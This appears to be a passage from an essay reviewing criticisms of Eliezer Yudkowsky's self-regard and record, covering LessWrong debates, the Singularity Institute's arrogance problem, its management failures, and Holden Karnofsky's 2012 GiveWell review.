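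The 2008 post suggests that Yudkowsky held this view fairly loosely. He wrote that when he was young he should have been comparing himself to Norvig, or "reaching up toward E. T. Jaynes", a physicist known for his work on probability. Both men had conventional academic training, and he did not suggest that it had harmed them. He may have mellowed since writing the page, but his comments fit better with the opinion that AI departments usually taught bad habits, which the ablest people overcame, than with a literal belief that the degree always did harm.

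### Who could build an AI, and who could build a safe one

The rest of *Above-Average AI Scientists* is better evidence of elitism than the doctorate sentence. Yudkowsky describes typical AGI researchers as having "no notion that it's wrong for an AGI researcher to be normal". At an early AGI conference, he sat at lunch with the head of a funded project at a major corporation, who turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that people did not have to pass any test before starting such a project.

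Yudkowsky attributed the quality of the AGI field to who chose to enter it. In the early days, he argued, someone as able as McCarthy would attempt human-level AI because nobody knew how hard it was. Later, people that able saw the difficulty and went into mainstream AI, which left AGI to those who underestimated the problem. This is a plausible account of how a field might lose its best people, but his evidence was mostly his impression of how people talked and what they put on their websites. He also said that only someone of "sufficient level" could see the difference. By that standard, a reader who looked at the same websites and disagreed was simply not able enough to judge.

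Yudkowsky wanted exceptional people because he thought nobody else could make an AI safe, though he thought others might be able to build one. He considered ordinary researchers harmless as individuals but dangerous as a "mob", because they could learn from one another's partial successes. Evolution had produced human intelligence by keeping what worked, through a process that involved no understanding, and a crowd of researchers might produce artificial intelligence with about as little control over the result.

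A commenter named James objected that most innovation comes from gradual improvement, so fifty people with master's degrees in chemistry would be worth far more than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. He expected general AI to grow out of services like Google search, without any precise theory. Someone else asked whether a fifty-fold difference in productivity between the weakest and strongest programmers would be surprising when the job was to invent new techniques. Large companies later built the leading AI systems through many successive improvements. This fits both James's forecast and Yudkowsky's fear of the mob, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary methods can make such systems safe.

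In the same post Yudkowsky admitted that comparing himself to other people with plans for AGI had left him "way too impressed with myself". He did not mention the page, but he wrote it in his early twenties and may well have been thinking of that period. RationalWiki quotes the lines about ordinary researchers but omits the admission.

Critics have other grounds for calling Yudkowsky grandiose. They count six places in an autobiographical text where he calls himself a genius, point out that he had published almost nothing outside his own institute and blogs, and quote a LessWrong reader's summary of his record as "grandiose plans, left unfinished". Their examples include Flare, a cancelled programming language. A history of announcing large projects and abandoning them is more relevant to the charge than a joke about degrees.

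### The meteorite remark

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), written by a graduate student in pure mathematics, based its case on something Yudkowsky said in a video interview that January. He said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, would have the task of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". This is a much more direct claim to personal importance than anything in the surviving extracts of the page, where he was describing a team.

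The student was mainly worried about the effect on listeners. Even if Yudkowsky's work was as important as he implied, outsiders lacked the information to confirm it, and people who hear an incredible claim from the champion of a cause tend to think less of the cause. Most of the clever people the student had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the student believed this had made them less willing to think about threats to humanity's survival. The student concluded that giving money to the institute probably increased those threats, and advised donors to wait until its staff were more careful about what they said.

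The evidence for this came from one person's acquaintances, and Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, thought its overall effect on interest in the subject was positive. Vassar, as the student understood him, answered that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be worth having. The student found this unconvincing and asked Vassar to correct any misunderstanding. If Vassar did mean it, he was making the same bet Yudkowsky had made in writing, that he could do without the people he scared away. The student objected that these people included good mathematicians.

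A newcomer to LessWrong commented that the post was, if anything, an understatement. The commenter's worst example was that Yudkowsky had recently berated a contributor called Roko over a post he considered dangerous, and had removed the discussion. Another commenter granted that Yudkowsky might be the most likely person to solve Friendly AI, but said that nobody should expect one person to solve a hard problem and that other fields did not treat their open problems this way. Someone who replied conceded that the situation wasn't "normal or good", blamed the lack of any real field of research, and predicted that this would be visibly less of a problem in ten years.

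In a note added to the post in 2014, the student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, mattered less than the student had thought, and no longer applied to MIRI.

### Muehlhauser asks for examples

In January 2012 the institute's executive director published *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (Muehlhauser, 2012), which asked LessWrong readers for the most egregious examples of arrogance and for advice on what to do. He quoted a friend who said that mathematicians and students at Caltech, a leading American science university, considered it taboo to advertise their own ability. The friend had not donated until meeting someone from the institute, partly because of Yudkowsky's "claim of world-class mathematical ability" and lack of technical publications.

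Nobody seemed to know where Yudkowsky had made this claim. A commenter who had asked around reported that people remembered him openly wishing he were better at mathematics, and that he had once looked for a mathematically skilled assistant. Someone speaking for the institute replied that it had considered hiring him an advanced tutor, and that he was "pretty damn good at math" but not at the level of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. In a separate discussion, a LessWrong reader recalled Yudkowsky saying, in effect, that he could write the code for an AI but that it would be immoral to do so yet. The reader became less sure after another commenter doubted he had ever said it. Because Yudkowsky had a reputation for boasting, people had evidently begun to remember boasts he hadn't made, such as the IQ threshold of 9000.

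Yudkowsky's modesty about mathematics raised a different problem. One participant wondered how anyone could be so concerned about AI and "not study math properly". Even if he had never claimed to be a great mathematician, critics could still ask whether he was equipped for the work.

Muehlhauser tried to answer the doubts with a list of achievements. He said that *Creating Friendly AI* had been far ahead of its time, that the essays on LessWrong were "simply awesome", and that Yudkowsky had written the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction ever. A critic said that a stranger would see the same list as an eleven-year-old document that its author now considered defunct, some blog posts that some people liked, and a rewritten Harry Potter. A supporter replied that the fan fiction was very useful for getting people their own age to take the risks seriously. The critic pointed out that it worked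 only on people who had read it, whereas a paper in a respected journal impresses even people who haven't read the paper.

Several commenters therefore wanted Yudkowsky to publish technical work. Muehlhauser agreed that this would help the institute's credibility but doubted that it was the best use of Yudkowsky's time. A commenter called Bugmaster knew what Muehlhauser meant, but warned him that his reply sounded as though Yudkowsky was always right and didn't need approval from "the unwashed academic masses". The joke about doctorates invites the same misunderstanding. Someone may have good reasons for not getting a degree or publishing in a journal, but a stranger sees only that he thinks highly of himself without having taken the usual test.

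Another commenter proposed a test of the institute's motives. A self-serving group would hire rarely, hide its finances, avoid prominent people and events, praise itself without concrete results, charge heavily for training, censor dissent and produce nothing useful. The commenter thought the institute clearly did not show four of these signs, and that the rest were uncertain or debatable. (Others in the thread would have disputed the one about censorship, because of Roko.) Someone pointed out in reply that the test would catch cynics but miss people who sincerely enjoyed feeling important. Such people would have plenty of work that might turn out to be brilliant, but nothing definitely brilliant, such as a new solution to a well-known practical problem. This is the most useful version of the grandiosity charge, because the institute could have refuted it by producing one result that outsiders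 already knew to be difficult.

### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky asked for much the same thing in May 2012, when he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He doubted that any people would be good enough for the work, though he did not object to the institute's wanting exceptional ones. He thought that switching on an AI would end in catastrophe more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. He wanted developers to build AI "tools" that suggest actions, as Google Maps suggests routes, before anything that acts by itself, so that people could experiment and learn from their mistakes.

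He criticized the staff because they and their supporters seemed to think, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which would not show that their author could play. As in 2011, he wanted achievements that would impress outsiders.

Karnofsky expected this belief to do practical damage. A group that considers itself unusually rational can blame every disagreement on other people's poor reasoning, and so never improve its own arguments. He also thought the institute was too selective, looking for people who shared its preconceptions when it decided whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. This differs from setting a high standard of ability, since an organisation can hire people of modest talent and still listen only to those who agree with it. The same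 objection can also be made against Yudkowsky's page, which said that the right people would need only a hint to work out the rest. Someone who reaches the same conclusions from a hint probably already thought much as he did.

Muehlhauser saw a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. The complaints he accepted included one about the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. In his full response, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he still defended the institute as an important place to donate.

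In a shorter comment he described how he had been repairing it. He had no management experience, and had solved almost every problem by reading expert recommendations, consulting people who had faced the same problem, and following their advice. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of the repairs could have come from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. One reader asked whether an institute that had ignored the basics in a subject with good introductory books might be doing the same when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The inference is suggestive but not strong, because bad managers can be good theorists. Another commenter, who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities develop, said that they normally took years to make changes that looked obvious afterwards.

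Yudkowsky explained that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". He had hoped that other people could run it while he did research and wrote, and donations had kept it going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. One LessWrong reader was struck that the institute had handed control to a recent intern with almost no outside reputation, and could think of only one established organisation capable of doing that. The handover counts against the idea that Yudkowsky thought he was good at everything. But it is compatible with the meteorite remark, in which he had a successor ready for the general responsibility but nobody yet for his own research.

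### Later complaints

Some outsiders didn't mind Yudkowsky's manner. Horgan, who interviewed him for *Scientific American*, found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writings and called it part of his charm (*AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

A more recent criticism concerns Yudkowsky's forecasting record rather than his manners. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and had not obviously learned from the apparent mistakes. It accepts that many people had good reason to respect how long he had thought about AI risk and how many of the early arguments were his. But it concludes that his record at least cancels this out, so his estimates of the danger should carry no more weight than those of other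 established researchers. Readers can check this complaint against dated forecasts, without having to judge his tone or intelligence. No book or article from 2025 or 2026 appears to cite "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" itself.
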